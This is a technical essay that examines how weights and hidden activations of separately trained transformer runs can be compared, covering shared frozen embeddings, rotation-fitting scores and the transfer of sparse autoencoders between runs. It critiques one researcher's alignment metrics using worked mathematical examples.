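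Suppose instead that the frozen output matrix reads all four coordinates and returns each as a score. Now *k* = 4 and no rotation remains, but the two models still give the same four scores, (*a*, 2*a*, 0, 0) for positive *a*. The scores match only because layer 2 clears the spare axis. A symmetry is usually defined as a change that preserves the outputs for every setting of the weights, and *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (Lim, Putterman and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition too. Swapping axes 3 and 4 inside the layers doesn't meet it. If layer 2 left the copy in place, the swap would change model A's scores from (*a*, 2*a*, *a*, 0) to (*a*, 2*a*, 0, *a*). Models A and B are therefore two different solutions to the same task. Reordering neurons or changing the basis within a head can't account for the difference either, because these changes don't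 change the stream.

With that output matrix, a search that rotates whole models faces a trade-off. Rotating model B to match model A removes the error in the layers, but it also changes B's output matrix, which had been identical to A's. Four of the matrix's 16 entries now differ by 1 between the models, giving a mean squared error of 0.25.

The fitted swap restores the reconstruction score to 1 with either output matrix, so finding a rotation that works at one site doesn't show whether the models differ by a leftover symmetry or have learned different solutions. Different solutions also don't have to be rotations of each other. Model B could write 3*a* on axis 4 and have layer 2 read it a third as strongly. For *a* = 2, its activation after layer 1 would have a length of about 6.3, compared with 2.8 in model A. Rotations preserve length, so none could map one activation to the other.

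Both explanations are open for the bracket runs, because *k* could be anywhere up to 64. Comparing two shared runs' activations along the *k* frozen directions, before any fitting, could help separate them. A leftover rotation doesn't change the part of the stream along those directions, so if leftover symmetry were the only difference between the runs, their activations would already agree there at every site.

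### Fixed classifiers in image search

Image search offers a practical reason to fix the output matrix. A search system stores a feature vector for every image in its gallery and compares each new query with them. After the network is retrained, its new vectors are usually not comparable with the old ones, so the system has to process the entire gallery again. *CoReS* (Biondi, Pernici and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by fixing the final classifier's weights before training. It sets them to the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle or tetrahedron, with one corner for each class and some in reserve for future classes.

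A simplex in *d* dimensions has *d* + 1 corners, the fewest output vectors whose differences can span the whole space. If two networks used these same output vectors and gave the same probabilities, their final features would have to be equal.

In the simplest experiment, Biondi and colleagues trained an image network on half of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 dataset, then trained a new one from scratch on all 100. The features had 99 dimensions. They tested the networks on 6,000 pairs of images from ten other classes, passing one image of each pair through the new network and the other through the old one, and used the angle between the two feature vectors to decide whether the images showed the same class. The score was 0.61 with the fixed classifier and 0.12 for networks trained independently. Using the old network for both images gave 0.60, and using an ordinary new network for both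 gave 0.65. The 0.12 is odd because half of the pairs matched, so guessing should be right about half the time. The fixed classifier clearly did better, but I would not rely on the exact size of the gap.

In the main runs, each new network also started from the same random weights as the last. To see how much this mattered, Biondi and colleagues trained sequences of ten networks, each on more classes than the one before. They counted how often searching an older network's gallery with a newer network's queries worked better than using the older network for both. It did for 51 per cent of pairs when all the networks started from the same weights and for 45 per cent when each had its own random start, with a standard deviation of about 10 points across 20 repetitions. The benefit of the fixed classifier therefore doesn't depend on a shared starting point, although one may help slightly.

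A follow-up paper, *Stationary Representations* (Biondi, Pernici and colleagues, 2024), proves that keeping the corners fixed gives the best average approximation to full compatibility. The proof assumes that each class's features fill a ball around the class's fixed corner, and that the ball shrinks as the network learns from more data. The approximation is imperfect because full compatibility requires images of different classes to be at least as far apart when one of them goes through the new network as when both go through the old one, and this condition can't be fully met on average.

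In the harder 2024 experiments, a network learned a sequence of tasks, and the researchers twice replaced it with a better one they had trained separately. The best method met the compatibility criterion for 95 per cent of pairs over 7 tasks and 65 per cent over 31, but it also used an extra loss that pulled each network's features towards those of its predecessor. Another method with the same fixed classifier and a different extra loss reached 5 and 21 per cent. Methods without a fixed classifier reached 1 per cent at most. Average search accuracy over 7 tasks varied less, at 68 per cent for the best method, 57 for the other fixed-classifier method, and 35 to 36 for the rest. A fixed output matrix thus seems to keep the final features broadly comparable, while close agreement takes an additional constraint during training.

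These experiments compared only final features, the only place where a shared output matrix should have this effect. They provide no evidence about the layers in between.

### Freezing weights in every layer

Lim and colleagues went further and froze some of the weights in every layer. In their main design, each neuron has its own random pattern of frozen incoming weights, and every run uses the same patterns and frozen values. Two neurons with different patterns are no longer interchangeable. The theorem behind the design applies when the frozen weights are zero. In that case, no reordering of the neurons preserves the network's wiring. In practice, the researchers found the frozen weights had to be much larger than the trained ones, with a typical size of 1 compared with about 0.03.

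They tested the design by averaging the weights of two trained networks and measuring the loss barrier at that midpoint. The table compares ordinary networks, ordinary networks after a search for the best reordering of their neurons, and partly frozen networks with no alignment. Each figure is an average over at least five pairs.

| Network and task | Ordinary | Ordinary, neurons reordered | Partly frozen |
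|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, handwritten digits | 0.188 | −0.006 | −0.012 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 images | 3.287 | 2.041 | 0.934 |
| ResNet eight times as wide, CIFAR-10 images | 2.640 | 0.509 | 0.031 |
| Graph network, research papers | 1.475 | 0.269 | 0.095 |

A ResNet is an image network with skip connections, and a graph network works on linked items, such as papers that cite each other. Frozen weights throughout the network made separate runs far more compatible, and in each case they helped more than reordering did.

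Shared frozen embeddings did not reliably bring the weights closer together. In a similar experiment with graph networks, the average distance per weight fell only from 0.000174 to 0.000159, while the barrier fell from 1.448 to 0.069. Among thousands of small ResNets, the partly frozen ones were further apart than the ordinary ones (0.0051 versus 0.0034). Compatibility can therefore improve without a similar drop in weight distance, which is a reason for caution about any claim based on a weight score alone.

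The constraint also slowed training. Ordinary ResNets took 11 epochs (passes through the training data) on average to reach 70 per cent training accuracy, while the most heavily constrained ones took up to 72. McCann's frozen matrices constrain a network much less, since they leave every weight in the blocks free to change in training.

### Symmetries that survive on real data

The frozen weights had to be large, even though zeros are enough to break the symmetry in theory. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) trace this to the data. They distinguish structural symmetry breaking, where no exact symmetry of the weights remains, from effective symmetry breaking, where separate runs actually give the same role to the same neuron. Real inputs rarely vary in every possible direction. If a neuron receives no input from one pixel of an image, the surrounding pixels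 may still provide enough information to estimate that pixel's brightness. Two neurons with different missing inputs can therefore compute the same functions on real images, and training can assign their roles either way round.

One of their experiments isolates this effect. Each input had 20 places and contained two random numbers, each copied to between one and ten of them. Each neuron could use a random 15 per cent of the places, and its weights for the rest were frozen at zero. With a single copy, a neuron has a 15 per cent chance of receiving a given number, so the pattern of missing inputs largely determines which neuron handles which number. With ten copies the chance is 80 per cent, and most neurons can handle either number. As expected, averaging two trained networks worked well with few copies and badly with many, even though the architecture had no exact reordering symmetry in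 either case.

Large frozen weights help because they make some roles cheaper than others. Bürgin and colleagues define the cost of a function for a neuron as the smallest trainable weights with which the neuron can compute it. Training tends to favour small weights, so a neuron usually gets a role that is cheap for it. When the frozen weights dominate, the cost of swapping two neurons' roles grows with the squared distance between their frozen weights, measured only along directions in which the data vary. For *m* neurons and data that vary in *q* dimensions, the smallest such distance is, with high probability, at least of the order of

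$$\sigma_F \,\sqrt{q}\; m^{-2/q}$$

where σ<sub>F</sub> is the typical size of the frozen weights. For 64 neurons and σ<sub>F</sub> = 1, this expression is about 0.02 when *q* = 2, 1 when *q* = 8 and 4.4 when *q* = 32. In two dimensions the neurons are so crowded that some pairs are almost interchangeable, whereas in 32 dimensions they have plenty of room.

The measured results followed the same order. The researchers trained partly frozen networks with 64 neurons per layer on artificial data and averaged the weights of two runs. Accuracy fell by 46.4 percentage points for data with two dimensions of variation, 15.7 points with eight and 6.1 points with 32. Each figure comes from only two pairs of networks, but the differences are large. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, directly averaging networks whose frozen weights were zero worked badly, as it does for ordinary networks, and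 reordering the neurons first helped about as much as usual. With large frozen weights, direct averaging worked for the MLPs and to some degree for the ResNets.

This theory is about neurons within a layer, so it applies to rotations of the residual stream only by analogy. For the bracket model's unused vocabulary, though, the parallel is exact on the input side. The 31 unused embedding rows help rule out rotations mathematically, but no input ever adds them to the stream. Directions that the data use only slightly pose a milder version of the problem, since rotating them changes the outputs very little. The limit of 35 directions is therefore more informative than the full 64 about how tightly the shared matrices constrain the bracket runs.

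## Why do the weights look better aligned when the embeddings are shared?

When McCann compared the weights of independently trained bracket runs, the scores were between 6.8 and 8.6, where 0 is a perfect match. For runs with the same input and output matrices, they were between 0.49 and 0.58. This improvement may come entirely from how the score is calculated. The score measures only the worst-matching matrix, and in the independent runs the worst matches are output matrices, which are identical across the shared runs.

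### How the score works

After folding the normalisation gains into the neighbouring weights, McCann searches for the changes that bring one run closest to a reference run without altering its outputs. The search can:

- reorder the heads in each attention layer
- rotate the coordinates inside each head, separately for the query–key pair and the value–output pair
- reorder the neurons in each MLP, and scale a neuron's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down, or the reverse
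- rotate the whole residual stream

It starts from 16 random head orders, each with and without a rotation of the stream, which makes 32 starts for each pair of runs. From each start it goes through six rounds of improving one kind of change while holding the others fixed. The score is the largest mean squared difference that remains in any weight matrix:

$$\text{score} = \min_{g}\ \max_{k}\ \frac{1}{n_k}\,\big\lVert W_k^{\text{ref}} - (g\cdot W)_k \big\rVert^2$$

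Here *g* stands for the permitted changes, *k* runs over the matrices, and *n<sub>k</sub>* is the number of entries in matrix *k*. Two runs pass if the score is below 0.001, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.03 per weight. McCann chose this threshold before seeing any results, and no pair came close to it.

Further optimising the stream's rotation lowered the shared runs' scores to 0.26–0.30. Before this step, all 32 starts had ended between 0.49 and 0.58, which McCann took as a sign that the remaining mismatch was real and not a result of a poor search. The lower scores weaken that argument, because they show that the starts had reached similar scores without finding the best alignment. Each score is therefore only an upper limit on how far apart the two runs have to be.

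### A maximum without its largest terms

Suppose two independent runs have errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 in three interior matrices, and 7.5 and 5 in two output matrices. Their score is the largest error, 7.5. If the runs shared their output matrices, those two errors would be zero and the score would fall to 0.5, even though the interior matrices would be no closer than before.

McCann's results follow this pattern. All of the excess in the independent runs is in the output matrices for tokens and depth, while the largest errors in the shared runs are in the second block's MLP. McCann likewise explains that identical matrices cannot add any mismatch. The fourteenfold improvement is therefore not evidence that sharing the boundary made the interiors more alike. It doesn't rule this out either, because McCann doesn't report a separate score for the interiors of the independent runs.

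Some of the error in the token matrix may not affect the model's answers, because 31 of the 40 vocabulary entries never occur. More than three quarters of the matrix could differ between runs with almost no effect on behaviour. The depth matrix has no unused columns, so they can't explain its error.

### The missing control

A control would score only the matrices inside the blocks, in both cohorts. The search should also exclude the boundary matrices, since they affect which rotation it finds. In the independent runs, the output matrices have the largest errors, so the search has to bring them closer together. In the shared runs, these matrices start out identical, so any rotation that moves them adds error.

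This restriction could be severe. For two matrices to differ by a mean squared error of 6.8, at least one must have a typical (root mean square) entry of 1.3 or more. If seed 0's output matrices are about that size, turning all their columns by an angle θ produces an error of

$$4 \times 1.3^2 \times \sin^2(\theta/2)$$

This reaches 0.28 at about 23 degrees. The search cannot turn these columns much further on average without raising the score, even if a larger rotation would match the interiors better.

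The control's scores also have to be compared with what unrelated matrices would score. If two unrelated matrices have a typical entry *s*, their mean squared difference is about 2*s*². McCann describes the pass mark of 0.001 as roughly one part in 100 of typical weight magnitudes, which could mean two things. If a difference of 0.03 (the square root of 0.001) is a hundredth of a typical weight, that weight is about 3, unrelated matrices would score about 20, and 0.28 is a close match. If 0.001 is a hundredth of a typical squared weight, the weight is about 0.3 and unrelated matrices would score about 0.2, so the worst interior matrices of the shared runs may be no closer than unrelated ones. The smaller weight is more plausible for a network of this width.

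Dividing each matrix's error by 2*s*² would settle this and also correct for arbitrary differences in scale. For example, doubling every neuron's incoming weights in the reference run and halving the outgoing ones doesn't change the function. But the search rescales the other run to match, so the error in the incoming weights quadruples.

McCann also tested the score on a deliberately damaged model, and the result shows that the score tracks behaviour only loosely. McCann averaged seed 0's output vectors for depths 0 and 1, for depths 2 and 3, and so on, so the model could no longer distinguish the depths in a pair. Its average divergence from the correct answers rose almost a thousandfold, from 0.00023 to 0.226. Yet its weight score against seed 0 was only 0.357, better than any shared run achieved in the first search, even though those runs give almost the same answers as seed 0.

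### Heads that do almost nothing

Two of the four heads in seed 0's second block are effectively unused. Replacing either head's output with its average raises the loss by less than 0.0001. Their value–output weights are still about as large as those of working heads. Training barely constrains these weights, so they differ between runs, and McCann notes that they account for a substantial share of the mismatch.

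Each head accounts for a quarter of every attention matrix in its block, so the two unused heads account for half. If the working half matched perfectly and the unused half were unrelated, the error would still be *s*², half the value for unrelated matrices. This raises the average error over all weights, which is 0.18 to 0.20 in the shared runs, and can distort the search, which matches both unused and working heads. It doesn't directly set the reported score, because the worst matches are in the MLP. An interior-only score should leave out heads that neither run uses.

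Restricting the search to rotations inside each head probably matters less, judging by *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026), which aligned pairs of public models and measured the loss barrier between them. For one pair of image transformers, the barrier was 1.48 with no changes of basis inside the heads, 0.88 with rotations, and 0.82 with general invertible changes.

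### Can one rotation align both weights and activations?

McCann tried to find a single rotation *R* that would align both, by minimising

$$L(R) = (1-\lambda)\,E_{\text{weights}}(R) + \lambda\,E_{\text{activations}}(R)$$

for λ = 0, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. At λ = 0 only the weights count. Every larger λ led to a rotation that was worse for both weights and activations. McCann concluded that the best rotation for weights and the best rotation for activations lie in "disconnected basins", like two valleys with a ridge between them that the optimiser can't cross.

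The two largest values of λ don't test this, at least with the formula as printed. At λ = 10 the weight error is multiplied by −9, so making the weights match worse lowers the loss. Suppose one rotation has a weight error of 0.2 and an activation error of 0.5, and another has errors of 0.5 and 0.6. The second is worse on both, but its loss is lower (1.5 versus 3.2).

At λ = 1 the weight error disappears, leaving an orthogonal Procrustes problem. Let the rows of *X* be one run's activations and the rows of *Y* be seed 0's activations on the same inputs. Then

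$$\lVert XR - Y\rVert^2 = \lVert X\rVert^2 + \lVert Y\rVert^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(R^{\top}X^{\top}Y\big)$$

and only the last term depends on *R*. The singular value decomposition *X*ᵀ*Y* = *P*Σ*S*ᵀ gives the exact solution, *R* = *PS*ᵀ. No rotation or reflection has a lower activation error, including the one that McCann found at λ = 0. An optimiser that ends with a higher activation error than that one has failed to find the minimum.

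The result at λ = 0.1 also suggests that the optimisation failed. The rotation it found has larger weight and activation errors than the rotation from λ = 0, so its joint loss is higher too. The same would be true if the formula is a misprint and the code adds λ times the activation error to the full weight error. In that case, the results at every λ above zero would show a failed optimisation. The optimisation at λ = 0.1 could still have worked if the loss averages over matrices while the reported error is for the worst one, because the average could have improved as the worst got worse. But averaging can't explain the result at λ = 1, where the weights have no influence.

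If the order and internal coordinates of the heads and neurons stay fixed, the joint problem has an exact solution for every λ from 0 to 1. Each squared weight error depends on *R* only through a term of the form tr(*R*ᵀ*M*), as the activation error does. Their weighted sum has the same form, so a single singular value decomposition gives the best *R*. Theus and colleagues use this solution for weights alone. Apart from ties, a function of this kind has only one local minimum among the rotations, so separate basins could appear only if the search also changes the heads and neurons, or if the loss depends on the worst matrix instead of a sum.

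A more likely problem is the way the optimiser represents the rotation. McCann uses the Cayley transform, *R* = (*I* − *A*)(*I* + *A*)⁻¹, and adjusts the antisymmetric matrix *A*. In two dimensions *A* contains a single number *a*, and the size of the turn is 2 arctan *a*. A turn of 90 degrees needs *a* = 1, 170 degrees needs 11.4, and 179 degrees needs 115. The optimiser therefore has to change *a* by more for each extra degree, and it never reaches a half turn. Li and Shen point out that the transform also can't represent reflections unless one adds a fixed change of sign. The best fit between two runs may well be a reflection.

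Their own experiments show how much the representation can matter. For two versions of Pythia-160m, one trained on the Pile and one on a copy with duplicates removed, fitting the weights alone barely lowered the barrier, from 6.28 to 6.04. Li and Shen then adjusted the alignment so that blends of the two models performed well. Adjusting one model gave a barrier of 0.41, or 0.27 if they first built the starting alignment into the weights. Adjusting both models lowered it to 0.18, even though they prove that this allows no alignment that adjusting one model doesn't. The optimiser found better solutions when the same problem was written differently, so a failed search is weak evidence that two models can't be aligned. (A low barrier on one text dataset isn't proof of a good blend, though. The original Pythia-410m answered 81.5 per cent of a set of science questions correctly, and the best blend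 answered 60 per cent.)

The best rotations for weights and activations could still differ for a simpler reason. The frozen output matrices limit the weight-based rotation, while hidden activations can rotate further. McCann acknowledges this limit and suggests a score that would avoid it. A fairer test would start from the exact solution for activations, refit the heads and neurons, and measure the interior weight error. If that error stayed well above the best value from a weights-only search, the conflict between weights and activations would be real. According to *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann has released the code, so this experiment would take little effort.

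### Comparing weights through the vocabulary

Another way to compare weights doesn't require fitting a rotation. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) take the dot product of each weight vector with every row of the same model's embedding, which gives one number per vocabulary item. Rotating the stream doesn't change these numbers, because rotations preserve dot products.

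Dar and colleagues tested this on versions of BERT, an early language model, trained from different random seeds. They correlated the projected weight vectors of two versions, averaged the absolute correlations for each pair of layers, and looked for the best one-to-one matching of layers. A layer in one model usually matched the layer at the same depth in the other, for both the MLP and attention weights. Without the projection, the matching looked random. This is good evidence that corresponding layers do related work, but weaker evidence about individual neurons, because the method averages over all the vectors in a layer.

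In a second experiment, Dar and colleagues used the vocabulary to translate activations between models. They fine-tuned the last three layers of a small GPT-2 to classify film reviews, then fed those layers activations from a larger GPT-2, converted through the two models' embeddings with no further training. Three of 11 attempts reached about 70 per cent accuracy, and the others did no better than chance, which is 50 per cent. A shared vocabulary is therefore an unreliable way to translate hidden activations, at least between models of different sizes.

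This method directly compares the weights of runs that share an embedding, but only along the directions that the embedding covers. It would miss most of the bracket model's stream, because that model uses only nine embedding rows. Pythia-70m is a much better candidate because its vocabulary is far larger than its width.

### Matching learned components of the weights

A newer approach breaks the weights into smaller pieces before comparing them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits each matrix of a 67-million-parameter language model into a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, that each read one direction and write one direction. Training favours decompositions in which each input needs only a few subcomponents, and requires the model to still work when any combination of the others is removed.

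One of their charts compares subcomponents "cross-model", but the models are decompositions of different sizes, all made from the same trained network. The chart shows how often a subcomponent of one decomposition has several matches in another, which would suggest that the larger one has split it. This was true of 2.7 per cent of subcomponents when the decomposition had eight times the capacity. For transcoders, which imitate an MLP using a few learned directions at a time, the figure was 57 per cent for a similar increase in size. The chart is evidence about splitting, not about whether separately trained networks have similar weights.

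Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed the same network again with different random seeds, and measured how closely each subcomponent matched its best counterpart. The average cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.52 for the reading vectors and 0.48 for the writing vectors. It was lower for whole subcomponents, at 0.28, because the similarity of two subcomponents is the product of the similarities of their reading and writing vectors, so two matches of 0.5 give 0.25. Before training, the figures were about 0.13 for the vectors and 0.01 for whole subcomponents.

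The decompositions are therefore far more alike than chance, but they don't contain all the same pieces even when the weights are identical. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest there may be many equally valid decompositions. Anyone using this method on separately trained runs would first have to fit a rotation, because these similarities depend on coordinates, and should then compare the result with 0.28 instead of 1.

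Bushnaq and colleagues' method for comparing attention heads is closer to what the bracket runs need. It measures how much two heads read from or write to the same directions, giving more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot. This would discount directions that the data never use, but not unused heads, because their inputs vary as much as those of other heads. Bushnaq and colleagues also calculate what two random heads would score without the weighting, the kind of baseline that McCann's weight score lacks. For heads of width 16 in a stream of width 64, their formula gives 16/(64 + 16 + 1), or about 0.2.

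## Do hidden activations match across runs before and after a fitted rotation?

Hidden activations don't match across runs before the rotation, even when the runs share their frozen input and output matrices. An SAE that McCann trained on one run usually reconstructs another run's hidden activations worse than a constant guess. After a fitted rotation, the same SAE works almost as well as it does on the run it was trained on. This is good evidence that the runs arrange their inputs in similar ways, but weaker evidence that they have the same features, because the SAE scores almost as well on random noise.

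### Applying one run's SAE to another run

For the shared bracket runs, McCann fed the same 1,024 sequences to all five models and recorded the residual stream at several sites. At each site, seed 0's SAE encoded and decoded the activations of every run. For Pythia-70m, McCann made the same comparison at seven sites, with seed 1 as the reference for the eight other runs.

If the SAE's output has the same mean and variance *V* as the activations it should rebuild, but is otherwise unrelated to them, the EV is −1, because the mean squared error is *V* + *V* = 2*V* and 1 − 2*V*/*V* = −1. An SAE that returns plausible activations for the wrong inputs would therefore score about −1. A much lower score means that the output varies too widely or has the wrong mean.

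### Finding the best rotation

The previous section gave the exact solution of the orthogonal Procrustes problem: *R* = *PSᵀ*, where *P*Σ*Sᵀ* is the singular value decomposition of *XᵀY*. Here *X* holds the second run's activations and *Y* the reference run's, with each run's mean subtracted. To see why no other rotation or reflection *O* does better, recall that the fit depends on *O* only through tr(*OᵀXᵀY*), which should be as large as possible. The singular values σ<sub>*i*</sub> on the diagonal of Σ are never negative, and

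$$\mathrm{tr}(O^{\top}P\Sigma S^{\top}) = \mathrm{tr}(Z\Sigma) = \sum_i z_{ii}\,\sigma_i, \qquad Z = S^{\top}O^{\top}P$$

*Z* is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every *z*<sub>*ii*</sub> equals 1, which makes *Z* the identity and *O* equal to *PSᵀ*.

A small case shows what the formula does. Suppose four inputs have the activations (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the reference run. The second run holds the same content after a quarter turn anticlockwise: (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Then

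$$X^{\top}Y = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2 \\ 8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 8 and 2, and the formula replaces both with 1. Multiplying by *R* takes (0, 2) to (2, 0) and (−1, 0) to (0, 1), so the fit undoes the turn.

The singular values are larger for directions that vary more in both runs, so if no rotation can align everything, the fit favors the directions with the most variance. A direction that doesn't vary has a singular value of zero, and *R* can map it to any direction not already taken by the others without changing the fit.

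Because rotations preserve dot products, a perfect fit is possible only if both runs give every pair of inputs the same dot product. The converse also holds, and *When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, 2025) extends it to approximate matches by showing that if the dot products nearly agree, some rotation or reflection brings the two sets of activations close together. A close fit would therefore mean the two runs place their inputs at similar distances and angles from one another. The random starting weights don't guarantee this, so a close fit would be a finding about what training does.

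### Scores before and after the rotation

The ranges in this table run over sites.

| | EV before rotation | EV after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared bracket runs, input site | same as within one run, to four decimals | no rotation needed |
| Shared bracket runs, hidden sites | negative at every site, as low as −6.56 with the larger SAE | 0.976 to 0.990 |
| Independent bracket runs | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
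| Pythia-70m | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |

The perfect score at the input site only confirms that the procedure works, because the shared runs' streams start out identical.

Yet the worst score in the table comes from a site just after the first attention layer, so one layer is enough to make the activations unusable for seed 0's SAE. The error there is 7.56 times the variance, whereas unrelated output of the right size would give an error of only 2 times the variance. The rest could come from the SAE's output being too large or from a difference between the two runs' means.

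Some of the improvement attributed to a rotation might come from correcting a difference in means. In the earlier example of two models that used different spare axes, correcting the mean alone raised the score from −2.5 to 0.5. McCann subtracts each run's mean before fitting *R*, but doesn't explain how the mean is added back before passing the rotated activations to the SAE. If the procedure adds seed 0's mean, some of the improvement comes from the change in mean, not the rotation. Scoring the activations after changing only their mean would show how much.

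Sharing the boundary improved the weight score fourteenfold, but it doesn't make one run's hidden activations readable by another run's SAE. After the rotation, the shared and independent cohorts score almost the same. McCann reaches the same conclusion, and the table supports it.

The Pythia results are less uniform. The highest score before rotation, an average of 0.75, must come from one of the first three sites, because all the later ones are negative. A score this high is surprising for runs that share no matrices. Either their early activations partly line up, or the SAE at that site can reconstruct activations in an orientation it wasn't trained on. If it can, a high EV there is weak evidence that two runs are aligned.

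Pythia's lowest score after rotation is 0.85, at the input site. McCann attributes this to the activations there having very low rank, meaning they vary in few directions. That explanation seems incomplete, since fewer directions should be easier to align. The runs may also have learned somewhat different relations between tokens, and no rotation would remove those differences.

McCann also compared checkpoints from steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a single Pythia run, at one middle layer. The SAE scored 0.907 on its own checkpoint, −0.86 on the other, and 0.73 on the other after a rotation. The remaining gap of about 0.18 is much larger than the gap between finished bracket runs, which is at most 0.025. So the score can detect a difference that a rotation doesn't remove, at least when one model has had only 2 per cent of its training, though McCann warns against relying on this one comparison.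 Between steps 30,000 and 58,000 of a bracket run, the scores were 0.90 to 0.95 before rotation and 0.98 to 0.999 after.

### Random noise scores almost as well

McCann also tested the bracket SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Covariance describes only how much the activations vary in each direction and which coordinates vary together. The random vectors scored between 0.94 and 0.98 at the hidden sites.

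*Features of SAEs are universal* describes this as noise reconstructing the activations better than the sibling models do. That can't be literally true, because noise unrelated to the activations would score −1 as a reconstruction of them. The figures make sense if the SAE received the noise as input and reconstructed the noise.

McCann uses this baseline to show how badly the SAE fails before rotation, but it matters more for the scores after rotation. The SAE reconstructs nearly all of the noise, even though the noise contains no depth counter or validity flag. It leaves 1.0 to 2.4 per cent of the variance unexplained for the rotated activations and 2 to 6 per cent for the noise, which is a small but real advantage. Most of the jump from a negative score to 0.98 could come from giving the activations the right mean and covariance.

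An SAE can score this well without relying on the true features because it has at least eight directions to combine for every coordinate of the stream. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how well reconstruction indicates that an SAE has found the true features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, one popular type of SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but closely matched only three of the 3,200 directions. Another type found nearly all of them. With more realistic frequencies, three of the four types tested explained about 71 per cent of the variance but found only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions.

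Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on a real language model with some of their parts fixed at, or held close to, random values. These SAEs explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for fully trained ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct well with largely arbitrary directions. McCann's scores are higher than any of these, so the comparison isn't exact, but the noise baseline suggests that the bracket SAEs have the same weakness.

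Another limitation is that the score compares the SAE's output with the rotated activation it received, rather than with the reference run's activation for the same input. If the second run had exactly the reference run's activations but assigned them to the wrong strings, the SAE would still score as well as it does on the reference run.

A direct test would measure how well the rotated activations predict the reference activations, input by input. The Procrustes fit already supplies the answer:

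$$1 - \frac{\lVert XR - Y\rVert^2}{\lVert Y\rVert^2} = \frac{2\sum_i \sigma_i - \lVert X\rVert^2}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

In the four-point example, the singular values add up to 10 and both squared lengths are 10, so the score is (20 − 10)/10 = 1. Sweeney's 0.15 for the two generations of Qwen is the same kind of score. Those models probably differ more than two runs with different seeds do, so the bracket and Pythia runs should score higher, but McCann doesn't report their scores.

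### Do the same features fire on the same inputs?

McCann's other measure does depend on matching inputs. For each feature of the reference SAE, it is the Pearson correlation, across all positions, between how strongly the feature fires on the reference run's activations and how strongly it fires on the second run's. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly. Both runs' activations go through the same SAE, so differences between separately trained SAEs can't lower the correlation.

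| | Shared bracket runs | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation before rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Average correlation after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Features above 0.5 before rotation | not reported | 0 to 8 per cent |
| Features above 0.5 after rotation | not reported | 15 to 51 per cent |

The correlations after rotation are far lower than the EVs. For comparison, the same measure gives 0.96 to 1.00 within a single bracket run.

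To see what such a correlation means, suppose a feature fires on 10 of 1,000 tokens in each run, always with the same strength, and that five of those tokens are the same. The correlation is

$$\frac{0.005 - 0.01^2}{0.01 - 0.01^2} \approx 0.49$$

For a rare feature that fires equally often in both runs, the correlation is close to the fraction of firings that coincide. Pythia's average correlations of 0.25 to 0.44 would then mean that between a quarter and a little under half of firings coincide.

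McCann concludes that rotation explains most of the difference between runs and that constraints from the output matrices explain a small remainder. The Pythia figures suggest a larger remainder. Even at the best site, about half of the features correlate at 0.5 or less. Correlations are lowest at the last site, which fits the idea that each run's unembedding shapes the stream there. But the highest average at any site is only 0.44, so the runs also disagree earlier in the model.

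Low correlations don't prove that the runs represent different things, either, because several of the SAE's features may represent the same thing. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two features can write in exactly the same direction without ever firing together, even if their SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. If the bracket SAE has two features that write the depth direction, each firing on different strings, a slight error in the rotation could move a string from one feature to the other. The reconstruction would hardly change, but the correlation for both features would fall.

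Suvorikova and colleagues compare SAEs with a method that can match one feature with several counterparts, weighting the matches by how active the features are. Applying it to the reference SAE's firing patterns on two runs would help distinguish a swap between redundant features from a real difference in content. Until someone does this, the correlations are best read as evidence of partial agreement, where an unknown share of the shortfall is due to the SAE.

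### One direction can carry most of the score

EV weights each direction by its share of the variance, and in language models a single direction often has most of it. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trace this to massive activations, unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, accounted for roughly 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance.

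If this direction has a share *w* of the variance, the EV splits into two parts:

$$\text{EV} = w\,\text{EV}_{\text{first}} + (1-w)\,\text{EV}_{\text{rest}}$$

Here EV<sub>first</sub> is the score along the dominant direction, and EV<sub>rest</sub> is the score for everything perpendicular to it. The formula is exact because the total squared error is the sum of the squared errors in these two parts.

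Take a stream of width 64 with a total variance of 100, of which the dominant direction has 95. Suppose that a rotation aligns this direction between two runs and leaves the other 63 in unrelated orientations. If the SAE rebuilds the dominant direction exactly and returns the mean for everything else, the error is 5 and

$$\text{EV} = 0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0 = 0.95$$

If it returns unrelated values of the right size for the other 63 directions, EV<sub>rest</sub> is −1 and the total is 0.90. If nothing matched, the total would be −1. So aligning one direction out of 64 can produce most of the improvement that McCann reports. A Procrustes fit is also likely to find this direction, because it prioritizes high-variance directions.

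Delisle and Tan found an extreme case in Qwen-2.5-7B, where their SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

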